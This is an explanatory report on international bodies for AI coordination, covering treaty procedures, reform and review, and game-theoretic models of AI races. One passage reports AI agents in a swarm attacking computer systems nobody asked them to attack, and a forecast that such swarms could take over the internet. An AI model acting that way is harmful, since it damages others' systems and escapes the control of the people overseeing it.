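# Reviewing and Reforming International Bodies for AI Coordination

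## International AI bodies and the ways they can be changed

States coordinate their policies on artificial intelligence (AI) through standing organizations, forums, expert panels and networks, most of which have taken up AI only since 2019. Some of these bodies summarize the science, others agree on principles or compare methods of testing AI systems, and a few rest on binding treaties. Each has a mandate, the tasks and powers its founders gave it with the AI of that time in mind. AI systems change within months, but international bodies may last for decades, so someone needs the power to change these bodies and a procedure for doing so.

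Two United Nations (UN) bodies illustrate the problem. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution of 26 August 2025, set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the UN Dialogue). The Panel consists of 40 experts who serve for three years and issue one summary report a year. The Dialogue is an annual meeting of governments and other interested groups, lasting two days at most. Both deal only with non-military AI. If a yearly report proves too slow, the Panel can only partly make up for it, by adding thematic briefs to its report and having its co-chairs update the Assembly up to twice a year. If states come to want scientific advice on military systems, only the General Assembly can give the Panel that task.

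How an international body's mandate should keep up with AI is still unsettled. The literature review *International AI Institutions* covers forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions and lists the rules for updating an institution's mission and mandate as an open question.

### The main bodies in December 2026

The international bodies that deal with AI form what scholars of international relations call a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions on one subject with no hierarchy among them. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to AI and cites a 2025 inventory by Geith and colleagues that lists more than a hundred institutions. Because no single authority stands above these bodies, whoever controls each one has to change it separately.

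The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich economies, issued AI principles in 2019. It now runs its AI work jointly with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which a group of mostly advanced economies launched in 2020. The G7, an informal group of seven large democracies, produced a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 through its Hiroshima process. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization separate from the European Union, adopted a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law that non-member states may also join (Council of Europe, 2024). A network links government institutes that study and test the safety of advanced AI. A series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. The newest body is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in July 2025.

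| Body | Founded | Members | Legal form | Who can change its rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | 2025 | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Part of the UN, under a General Assembly resolution | The General Assembly, by a new resolution |
| UN Dialogue | 2025 | Governments and other stakeholders; open to all UN members | Part of the UN, under the same resolution | The General Assembly, by a new resolution |
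| OECD with GPAI | AI principles 2019, GPAI 2020, joint since 2024 | OECD members and further GPAI states committed to human rights and democratic values | Treaty-founded organization with a voluntary partnership; the principles are not binding | OECD governments by mutual agreement; GPAI's members for the partnership's own work |
| G7 Hiroshima process | 2023 | The G7 states and the European Union | Informal; voluntary principles and code | The G7 governments, by agreement |
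| Council of Europe convention | 2024 | States that ratify, from inside or outside the Council | Binding treaty | The Council's Committee of Ministers and the parties, by amendment |
| Network of AI safety institutes | 2024 | Institutes or offices of a small group of governments | Informal network | The participating governments and institutes, by agreement |
| AI summits | 2023 | Governments that the host invites; the list varies | Series of meetings with non-binding declarations | Each host, with the governments that attend |
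| WAICO | 2026 | 38 founding members by China's count | Treaty-founded organization, not yet fully set up | Its member states, under the founding agreement |

Some legal forms have more formal structure to change than others. *International AI Institutions* distinguishes formal organizations with a founding document, treaty bodies or secretariats that mainly support one treaty, and informal groups such as the G7. Guey and colleagues measured something similar by scoring fifteen instruments and institutions from 0 to 5, with one point each for a published charter, a dedicated secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a clear list of members. GPAI, the OECD principles and the Council of Europe convention each scored 4. The UN bodies, the Hiroshima process and the network of institutes scored 3, the summits 2, and WAICO 1. WAICO's score dates from June 2026, before any state had signed its agreement,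 and is probably too low today.

A high score can both help and hinder reform. Members of a body with a charter and voting rules know which text they would have to change and how many of them must agree, but they have to follow that procedure. Members of an informal process can change course at their next meeting, but they can also let the process lapse without anyone deciding to end it.

### From signature to entry into force

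WAICO's first months show how a body is formed by treaty. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) records that 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more, including Viet Nam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). A state that signs declares that it intends to join. It usually does not take on the treaty's obligations yet, but in the meantime it must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

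A state next ratifies the treaty, formally consenting to be bound by it, usually after its parliament has approved it. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that Chinese lawmakers voted to ratify the WAICO agreement on 6 November. Kazakov's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reported on 18 November that Russia's government had accepted the agreement by decree. The Russian foreign ministry has to notify China's government. "Acceptance" and "approval" have the same legal effect as ratification but often involve a simpler domestic procedure.

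A treaty becomes binding only when it enters into force. Most treaties with many signatories require a minimum number of ratifications first. The Council of Europe convention requires five, at least three of them from Council members. States for which a treaty is in force are called its parties.

The meaning of "member" is unclear at this stage. The day after the Shanghai ceremony, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a grouping of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, listed 29 "member states", although none had yet ratified. On 9 November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman counted 38 founding members and called China the first to ratify, while still describing the organization as in preparation, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Some treaties give signatories a role before they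 ratify. The founding agreement of the Global Green Growth Institute, as published by GGGI (2018), makes a state a member only when it becomes a party, but it allowed signatories that had not ratified when it entered into force to vote at the first session of the assembly and to sit on the council.

These steps take time even for willing governments. Sixteen weeks passed between the Shanghai ceremony and the first ratification, which came from the state that had proposed WAICO and would host it. An amendment that needs ratification must go through much the same domestic process in many states at once.

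States also need a rule for making decisions when they meet. Under majority voting, a proposal passes if enough members support it. The UN General Assembly, for example, decides ordinary questions by a simple majority of those present and voting, and important ones by two-thirds. Under consensus, the chair declares a proposal adopted without a vote if no state formally objects. An unenthusiastic state can let a measure through by staying silent. Any state can also block a measure, which protects it from rules it opposes but lets the most reluctant state hold back the rest. *International AI Institutions* leaves open whether a future AI body should use consensus or simple majority.

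Changing a founding treaty often takes more than a vote at a meeting. Under a common rule, two-thirds of the members present must adopt an amendment, and two-thirds of all members must then accept it through their own constitutional procedures. Even then, an amendment that creates new obligations may bind only the states that have accepted it.

### Degrees of change

Reform, meaning an actual change to a body's rules, mandate, membership, voting or budget, can be slight or drastic. Suppose that forty states have concluded a treaty on the training of AI models, the computing process that gives a model its abilities. Each state must report to a small secretariat every training run that uses more than a set amount of computation. The parties could change this arrangement in six ways, here in rough order of difficulty:

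1. New interpretation. Developers have begun to put finished models through long further rounds of training. The parties declare that "training run" includes these rounds, and leave the text as it is.
2. Adjustment of a number or list. The threshold stands in an annex, and a meeting of the parties lowers it to a tenth of its former value, with no new ratification.
3. Change of procedure. The parties decide to meet every six months instead of every two years, and to let their technical committee act by a three-quarters majority instead of by consensus.
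4. Amendment. The parties add an article that obliges each state to admit inspectors to its large data centers. The new article binds a state only after that state has ratified it.
5. New mandate or merger. The secretariat, which has so far only collected reports, receives the task of testing models itself. Alternatively, it merges with a separate testing institute, and the parties must combine two staffs, two budgets and two lists of members.
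6. Termination. A wider agreement has made the treaty unnecessary. The parties end it, and have to settle what becomes of the staff and of the confidential reports.

Interpretation is easy because it needs no new treaty text, and it can widen a treaty's scope quite far. *International AI Institutions* describes proposals to bring AI under existing treaties through explanatory memoranda from states or resolutions of a treaty's working parties. However, the treaty's wording limits what interpretation can do. If the treaty covers training, the parties can argue about what counts as training, but they could hardly read a duty to admit inspectors into it. A state that dislikes an interpretation can also object that the other parties have in effect amended the treaty without its parliament's approval.

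The order is only a rule of thumb, and it fails most often for procedure. Many bodies can change their meeting schedule by a simple decision, but a voting rule may be written into the treaty itself, and the rule for making amendments may have special protection. The executive board of the Common Fund for Commodities (2026), an intergovernmental fund for commodity development, recommended amendments to the fund's founding agreement, some of which changed the amendment procedure. Under the agreement, a change to that procedure takes effect only when every member has accepted it. The board had negotiated the amendments as one package to be adopted by a single decision, so the whole package needed every member's acceptance to take effect. Such bundling may help states reach a bargain, but it also lets the slowest member delay changes that might have passed more easily alone.

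A body's legal form can also change this order of difficulty. Widening a mandate is among the harder changes for a body founded by treaty, but it is legally simple for the UN Panel. The General Assembly created the Panel by resolution and could widen its mandate by another, without national ratifications, though finding the votes would still be politically difficult. Termination may even be the easiest outcome if the founders included a sunset clause, which ends a body or rule on a set date unless its members renew it, because those who want the body to survive must then secure its renewal.

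Mergers can also be difficult because bodies have different conditions of membership. Guey and colleagues found that the G7's Hiroshima process, GPAI and the network of institutes admit participants on the basis of shared values, while WAICO's proposed design was open to any sovereign state. They also built an index that adds up the emphasis a founding text places on sovereignty, development and openness, and subtracts its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2.0 and the Hiroshima process −1.5. The exact figures need not carry much weight, since they rest on coarse coding by a team based largely at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The different entry rules alone would make a merger between WAICO and a values-based club difficult, because one side would have to give up its condition of membership.

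### Three meanings of "review"

Reform often begins with a review, but diplomats use that word for three different exercises. In a review of conduct, the members examine whether each of them has kept its promises. Under the invented treaty, a committee might check whether a particular state had reported all its large training runs. In a review of the rules, the members consider whether the promises are still the right ones, for instance whether the reporting threshold still covers the models that worry them. A review of the body covers whether the secretariat has the right tasks, whether the institution is worth its budget, and whether it should exist at all. The General Assembly has provided for a decision of this last kind. During a wider review at the session that opens in September 2027, it may decide whether the terms of reference of the UN Panel and the UN Dialogue continue.

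A review of whether states follow the rules can find nothing wrong even when the rules themselves no longer work. Suppose developers learn to build dangerous models with a hundredth of the computation they once needed. All forty states could still report faithfully on every run above the threshold, although the threshold no longer served its purpose. Only a review of the rules would reveal this. Such a review need not lead to any change, so the parties might still decide to keep the threshold where it was. States' conduct matters a great deal to whether agreements work, but it is a separate subject. From here on, "review" means a set procedure for examining the rules or the body itself.

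## Why failure to coordinate on AI is treated as a major risk

The usual argument for international coordination on AI starts from competition. Testing a system thoroughly takes time and money, and a company or government that spends both may fall behind one that does not. Every developer might prefer that all of them take more care, but still take less because it expects the others to take less. If an accident could harm people everywhere, no government can remove the danger just by regulating its own companies well. Economists and political scientists have turned this argument into formal models, which are useful mainly because they show what the conclusion depends on.

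### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

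Armstrong and colleagues assumed that each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A team values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The researchers looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

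Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D and takes precautions s. To overtake, the rival must cut its own precautions to just below s − D. It then wins with an AI that works with a probability of about s − D, which is also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, which gives the rival an expected payoff of s(1 − e). Undercutting therefore gives the rival a higher expected payoff whenever s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can take precautions of at most D/e without giving the rival a reason to undercut it.

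With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader can take precautions of only 0.2 without giving its rival a reason to overtake it, so the risk of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can take precautions of 0.4, and the risk is 60%. If it chose 0.6 instead, the rival could win with precautions of just under 0.4, for a payoff of about 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it let the leader win. The leader can take full precautions only when its lead is at least as large as the enmity between the teams.

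No team in this model is ignorant or reckless. Each knows the risk exactly, and none prefers a disaster to any other outcome.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when chance sets each team's capability somewhere between 0 and a maximum. A high maximum means that skill counts for more than corner-cutting. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster when the maximum is 2 and enmity is 1:

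| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the leader is more likely to have a close rival. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a large field.

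Surprisingly, more information usually raises the danger as well. A leading team that learns a rival is close behind will cut precautions to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing about its position cannot tell whether cutting them would help. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

The model shows that well-informed teams can run a very high risk that all of them would like to avoid. Its percentages are not forecasts, since nobody has measured enmity between AI developers on a scale from 0 to 1. Armstrong and colleagues thought that trust-building, shared technology and joint projects could reduce enmity, and that an agreement might let teams take more care than they would at equilibrium.

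### When luck matters and rivals can respond

In this model the highest score always wins, but research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, kept most of the structure, made the players two states, and added a parameter they call decisiveness, which sets how reliably the higher score wins. In their formula, a state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 73% when it is 5 and 98% when it is 20. The earlier model is the case in which decisiveness is infinite.

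Risk mostly rises with decisiveness, because states are tempted to cut precautions only if doing so is likely to change the result. Two states that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but cut precautions sharply if they turn out to be close. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge when decisiveness was below about 6, and more dangerous above it.

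Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the arms races of the twentieth century. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, so the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when American officials learned the truth, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented that race, but information can also speed one up. In 1957, the public launch of the satellite Sputnik showed American leaders how close the competition was and led them to accelerate a program they had neglected. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer roughly one case for each prediction, so the history illustrates their model without really testing it. They also admit that decisiveness is hard to quantify.

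If they are right, a coordination body that publishes each country's progress could make a race safer while it is early and uncertain, but more dangerous once it is late and predictable. The reporting rule might therefore need to change as the technology matures.

In both models, the players choose their precautions once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and continuously adjust their speed, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster can occur that permanently ends both firms' profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If the risk is high, racing is not an equilibrium, and the firms can sustain "pacing", in which the leader waits for safety knowledge to catch up. At intermediate risk, either can happen, depending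 on what each firm expects the other to do.

The firms may not slow down until the risk of disaster is uncomfortably high. When two firms are level with each other and at the limit of what is safe, both do better by pacing only if the hazard of disaster is at least as large as the profit growth they give up. If racing would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year and pacing by 5%, the hazard would have to reach about 5% a year before pacing was the better choice. A hazard of 1% a year, which most governments would presumably find alarming, would not hold back two firms that cared only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also counted the losses to society.

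They also found that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide their newest systems, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information was usually harmful. But in their race each team chooses only once, so news of a close rival can only prompt it to cut corners. In a continuing race, a firm that can see its rival holding back has a reason to hold back too. A body that meets regularly and can respond to what it learns is closer to a continuing race, which is probably the better argument for transparency.

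Models also differ on whether fear of a shared disaster restrains competitors. Players in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) race however large the catastrophe would be. That paper says rivals may see coming second as an infinite loss, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model lose only some profit by falling behind. Whether this fear would restrain governments therefore depends largely on how they compare defeat with disaster, which no model can determine.

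### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Two simple games, the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma, help show what a coordination body would have to do. In both, each side either holds back or races, and each prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race. The games differ in what a side gains by racing while the other holds back. The table gives one side's payoffs. The assurance game's payoffs come from the research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, and changing one of them turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

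| One side's choice | If the other holds back | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back (either game) | 3 | 0 |
| Race, in the assurance game | 2 | 1 |
| Race, in the prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whether the other holds back (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0). Both sides therefore race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by holding back. In the assurance game, each side does best by holding back if it is sure the other will too. Game theorists often call it the Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice if a side thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

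*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applies this reasoning to AI companies. It identifies five things that make cooperation more likely: trust that the other side will cooperate, a larger shared gain from cooperating, a smaller loss for a side that cooperates alone, a smaller reward for exploiting a cooperative rival, and a larger shared loss if nobody cooperates.

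If the AI race is an assurance game, a coordination body can achieve a lot by building trust between its members. It can compare test results, let inspectors confirm what members report, and give officials a place to explain an ambiguous act before a rival responds to it. It may not need the power to punish. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, the same body would fail even with perfect inspection, because each member would still gain by racing. It would have to change the payoffs, for example by fining members that break the rules or by sharing valuable research only with those that follow them.

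Askell and colleagues point out that any change of payoffs or trust that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a Stag Hunt, but the reverse is not true. A body strong enough for a prisoner's dilemma should therefore work in either case, but states may refuse to join a body with real penalties when they would have accepted one that only inspected. Choosing between the two still requires a judgment about which game the states are in.

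Analysts disagree about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, as two titles show: RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* and the forum essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*. The essay's nuclear example suggests that the answer can depend on the stage of a technology. Building nuclear weapons may be a prisoner's dilemma, since a state gains by having them when its enemy does not. Using them when both sides could destroy each other is closer to a Stag Hunt. Similarly, states might have good reason to race for useful AI systems and equally good reason to jointly refrain from releasing one that none of them could control.

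Repetition also matters because players who meet repeatedly can punish cheating later, which can make a prisoner's dilemma behave more like a Stag Hunt. Askell and colleagues warn that if AI advances very fast, the race may come to resemble a game played only once, and the threat of later retaliation loses its force. This warning has become more relevant since they wrote it.

### Who states the risk, and in what terms

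The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote in its first report that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The report mentions novices using AI for cyberattacks or biological harm, and the lack of reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It calls existing governance instruments fragmented and notes that their effectiveness is rarely measured. The UN's page for the Panel's *Preliminary Report* gives as its central warning that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

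The Panel also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they make serious decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. At the report's launch in July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). He warned that governments and the public would lose influence over the result if AI kept developing without common rules. The Panel's statement carries weight because its members come from many countries, including China and the United States, and broadly agreed on the text. However, the statement does not endorse the race models. A gap between capabilities and safeguards could open even with only one developer.

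Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that a commercially driven race to the bottom can make AI's risks more acute, and that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons: AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. This forecast is one executive's judgment, though he is unusually well informed.

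Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) called a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Amodei wanted the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls on China.

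Support for pacing has spread well beyond Anthropic. Fudenberg and Koh report that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. They also report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that nobody wins an AI race outright. Armstrong and colleagues assumed a finishing line and an enormous prize for crossing it first. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records doubt that any company or country could ever say it had won, since capabilities would keep improving. Business history gives this doubt some support. Latecomers can copy a pioneer's research and avoid its mistakes, and Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of being first.

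The objection weakens the most extreme results, because a developer that can catch up next year has less reason to gamble today, but it does not remove the problem. Askell and colleagues reply that a race without an end can still push companies to cut corners if being ahead brings at least a moderate advantage and several companies are close together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, which has no finish line, firms still race when the hazard is low.

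Another reason for doubt is that drug companies also compete to be first, yet they have not abandoned safety. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulation, legal liability and customers, which together make a company pay for its own failures. A skeptic could conclude that AI needs good national law rather than a new international body. But AI companies can move, so countries may compete to attract them with weaker rules, and a company or insurer may be unable to pay for a very large disaster.

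Critics also ask who would gain from an agreement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that an unregulated race is likely to lead to bad outcomes but objects to letting the leading company design the rules. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had already predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The worry is reasonable because a limit on new systems protects whoever has the best existing ones, and large companies can more easily afford costly tests. Similarly, a country without advanced AI may see such a limit as a way to keep it behind.

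A partial reply is that companies can cooperate on safety and still compete on everything else. Askell and colleagues distinguish such cooperation from the collusion that competition law forbids. Amodei's outside evaluators would also limit a company's power to judge itself. Karpf's question about who writes the rules would remain, and the answer depends on the membership and voting arrangements of whatever body is in charge.

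Some governments reject strong international rules. In November 2026 US President Donald Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*. A government may think winning the race is safer than trusting an agreement. The model of Armstrong and colleagues gives this view some support, since a leader that is further ahead can take more precautions. But measures that increase a lead may also increase enmity. In the model, if the lead grew from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity doubled from 0.5 to 1, the risk of disaster would rise from 60% to 70%.

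*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives a different reply, that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) leaves less time for safety research. Researchers use each generation of AI systems to study how to make the next one safe, so if racing doubles the speed of development, they have only half as long to work with each generation. A country that wins the race may therefore understand its system less well than if it had developed it more slowly.

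### What changes after signature

Even if governments overcome these objections and sign an agreement, it may later come under pressure that did not exist when they negotiated it. In the two-team model, for example, they might sign when the leader is ahead by 0.5 and enmity is also 0.5. The leader would then take full precautions even without the agreement. If the rival later closes the gap to 0.1, the leader acting alone would take precautions of only 0.2, which implies a disaster risk of 80%.

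Something similar can happen in the assurance game. When the agreement is signed, a side that races while its partner holds back gets a payoff of 2, so it will hold back only if it is more than 50% confident that its partner will too. If new uses for AI raise that payoff to 2.5, it needs to be more than 67% confident. At 3 or above, no amount of confidence is enough. Inspections that provide enough confidence in the first year could therefore fall short in the fourth, even if their quality hasn't changed.

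*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies pacts in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being ahead are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. In a related model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile laggard leaves a risky technology alone until it catches up with the leader. Both results imply that technical progress by one side can undo a bargain that both sides had been keeping.

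The relevant actors also change. The UN Panel estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, so an agreement between the two would cover most of it. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed at general AI, and warns that the least cautious of many developers may determine the outcome for everyone. An agreement between two governments no longer protects either of them once a developer in a third country comes close to the leaders.

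The AI behaviors that count as dangerous also change. Amodei thinks calls to pause AI made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Three years later, the behavior of a swarm of agents was one of his two main reasons for slowing down. If governments had written an agreement in 2023 based on the models they could test then, it would probably have had no rule about such swarms.

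## What theory says about building revision into an agreement

Governments that sign an agreement on AI can be fairly sure that parts of it will turn out to be wrong, even if they cannot yet tell which. They can make the agreement permanent and try to amend it when problems arise, or decide in advance when and how to reopen it. Political scientists have built models of this choice, mostly with trade, arms control and the environment in mind.

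### A limited term as a way of learning

*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models two states that know how much an agreement will bring them in total but not how much each will get. In one example, a joint research venture will earn $25 billion. Both states invest the same amount and expect half the profit, but neither can tell in advance whose industry will make better use of the results.

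The two states divide a total gain g on terms that should give the first state m and the second g − m. In practice, the first gets m + e and the second gets g − m − e. The value of e is random, but it is fixed when the agreement begins. Each state's income also varies from period to period for unrelated reasons, such as the weather. The states see only their total incomes, so they have to estimate e from totals that include this noise.

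The game has four steps:

1. The states agree on the expected division. They also choose between one agreement that lasts two periods and two agreements of one period each, with a renegotiation in between.
2. The results of the first period arrive, and both states use them to estimate e.
3. If they chose the short term, they pay a cost to renegotiate, and they change the terms so that each again expects its original share. If they chose the long term, the old terms continue, unless one state finds them so bad that it breaks the agreement and pays a penalty.
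4. The results of the second period arrive, and the game ends.

Koremenos assumed that states are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a guaranteed gain to a gamble with the same average gain. A short agreement appeals to them because it stops an unlucky division of the gains from lasting. States that did not mind risk would always choose the long agreement and avoid the effort of renegotiating.

Her simulations show why noise matters. Each state normally earns 20 per period, and the agreement adds 8, or an expected 4 each. Both e and each state's noise can be −2, 0 or 2. Without noise, incomes of 26 and 22 would reveal that the first state was getting 6 of the 8. With noise, if both states earn 24, the division may be equal, but the first state may also be getting 6 in a bad year while the second gets 2 in a good one. If each quantity has a 40% chance of being 0 and a 30% chance of each other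 value, the states can be only 54% confident that the division is equal, compared with 40% before they started.

In Koremenos's model, states value a short term more when they are less certain about the division. In the simulations, they preferred the long agreement when an uneven division was 60% likely and switched to the short one at some point before it became certain. More noise makes a short term less valuable, because states learn less and so have less to correct. When Koremenos let the game run indefinitely, states waited longer to renegotiate in noisier conditions. Higher renegotiation costs also lead them to renegotiate less often, or never.

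For AI these results conflict. Nobody knows which countries would gain most from a limit on training runs, which favors a short first term. But if two years pass without a serious accident, the limit may have worked or the world may have been lucky. It would take more than two years to tell, which favors a longer term. The model also assumes that states have one fact to learn and that it stays true, whereas what they learn about AI in the first term may be out of date in the second. Koremenos suggests that under repeated shocks states may prefer a series of short agreements. If there are too many parties for that, they may set up an institution with the power to adjust the terms, as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can. This variant probably fits AI better than her main model.

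Koremenos applied the main model to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to last forever. States without nuclear weapons had more to lose, since they would be giving up an option that others kept. Italy's delegate objected that "it is not the lot of man, to pledge eternity". The negotiators compromised on a first term of 25 years, followed by a conference on whether to extend the treaty. Koremenos argues that by the time the conference made it permanent in 1995, the parties had learned how it worked for them. The case fits her model well, although she acknowledges that a single case cannot test it.

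### Why uncertainty also leads states to want vetoes

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, put this idea into a wider theory that states deliberately choose the rules of international bodies to solve particular problems. One of their conjectures is that states make an institution more flexible when they are more uncertain about the state of the world. Koremenos reports that this conjecture was the best supported in the project's eight case studies. This is only moderate evidence, because the editors had asked the contributors to start from the conjectures.

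Theorists distinguish two kinds of flexibility. An escape clause lets a country suspend an obligation in exceptional circumstances, such as a sudden surge of steel imports, without changing the rules. A sunset or renegotiation clause requires countries to reconsider the rules themselves. AI agreements may need both, but an escape clause would not help much if the technology the rules govern had changed.

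Another conjecture is that agreements become less flexible as the number of parties rises, because larger groups find it harder to renegotiate and more states can hold out. Koremenos and colleagues point out that some forty countries renegotiate their commodity agreements much less often than the G7 countries renegotiate their monetary ones. Frequent revision would therefore be harder for a worldwide AI body than for a small club, even though both face the same technology.

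They also expect uncertain states to demand more control, including vetoes, so that they can block results they did not foresee. If these conjectures are right, the uncertainty that leads states to ask for a review clause also leads them to insist on consensus at the review. An AI body could easily end up with both, and its members could then meet every two years and agree that the rules were out of date without agreeing on how to change them.

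### Does expected renegotiation weaken commitment?

The case against planned renegotiation is that states will take an agreement less seriously if they know it may soon end. American and Soviet negotiators argued in the 1960s that a fixed end date for the nuclear treaty would push states to get weapons ready by that date. Similarly, a government bound by a three-year limit on training runs might let its companies build the data centers for a much larger run in year four.

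Renegotiation also encourages hold-up, in which a state threatens to block an agreement that everyone needs unless it gets a larger share. Koremenos and colleagues accept that this is a real drawback. A state can make such a threat even if the agreement has no expiry date. In 1984 Margaret Thatcher won back about two-thirds of Britain's payments to the European Economic Community, reportedly by threatening to withhold all of them.

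Defenders of short terms reply that a permanent agreement makes the first negotiation harder. James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, describes cooperation as two linked problems, bargaining over which deal to make and then enforcing it. If states expect to deal with each other for a long time, enforcement becomes easier but bargaining becomes harder, because a state that accepts a poor deal must live with it for longer. Koremenos argues that a chain of short agreements could solve both problems, because each negotiation has lower stakes and a state that cheats in the first term can still lose the benefits of the second. This works only if states expect the chain to continue, and it can break, as it did when the United States left the International Coffee Agreement at the end of one of its terms.

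A rigid agreement may also break, or never be made. In Koremenos's simulations, the value of the long agreement falls suddenly once the division is uncertain enough that an unlucky state would rather pay the penalty than stay. In a later article, *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005), she argues that states may refuse to commit if they expect their benefits to change with circumstances, and that a limited term insures them against this. According to *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, a state that expects to grow stronger gives something up when it joins an agreement that is hard to leave. A government that expects its AI companies to catch up with the leaders would therefore have a reason to resist a permanent agreement.

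Much of this dispute depends on what happens if the renegotiation fails. In Koremenos's model, the agreement ends with its term, so a state that blocks a new deal frees itself from the old one. If the old rules instead stay in force until the parties agree on new ones, a state that dislikes them gains much less by blocking, but a state that likes them can keep them by doing nothing. Keeping the old rule in force seems the better default when its lapse could be dangerous, as with a duty to report large training runs. A sunset clause makes more sense for a restriction that is likely to become pointless.

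### Scheduled occasions and shocks

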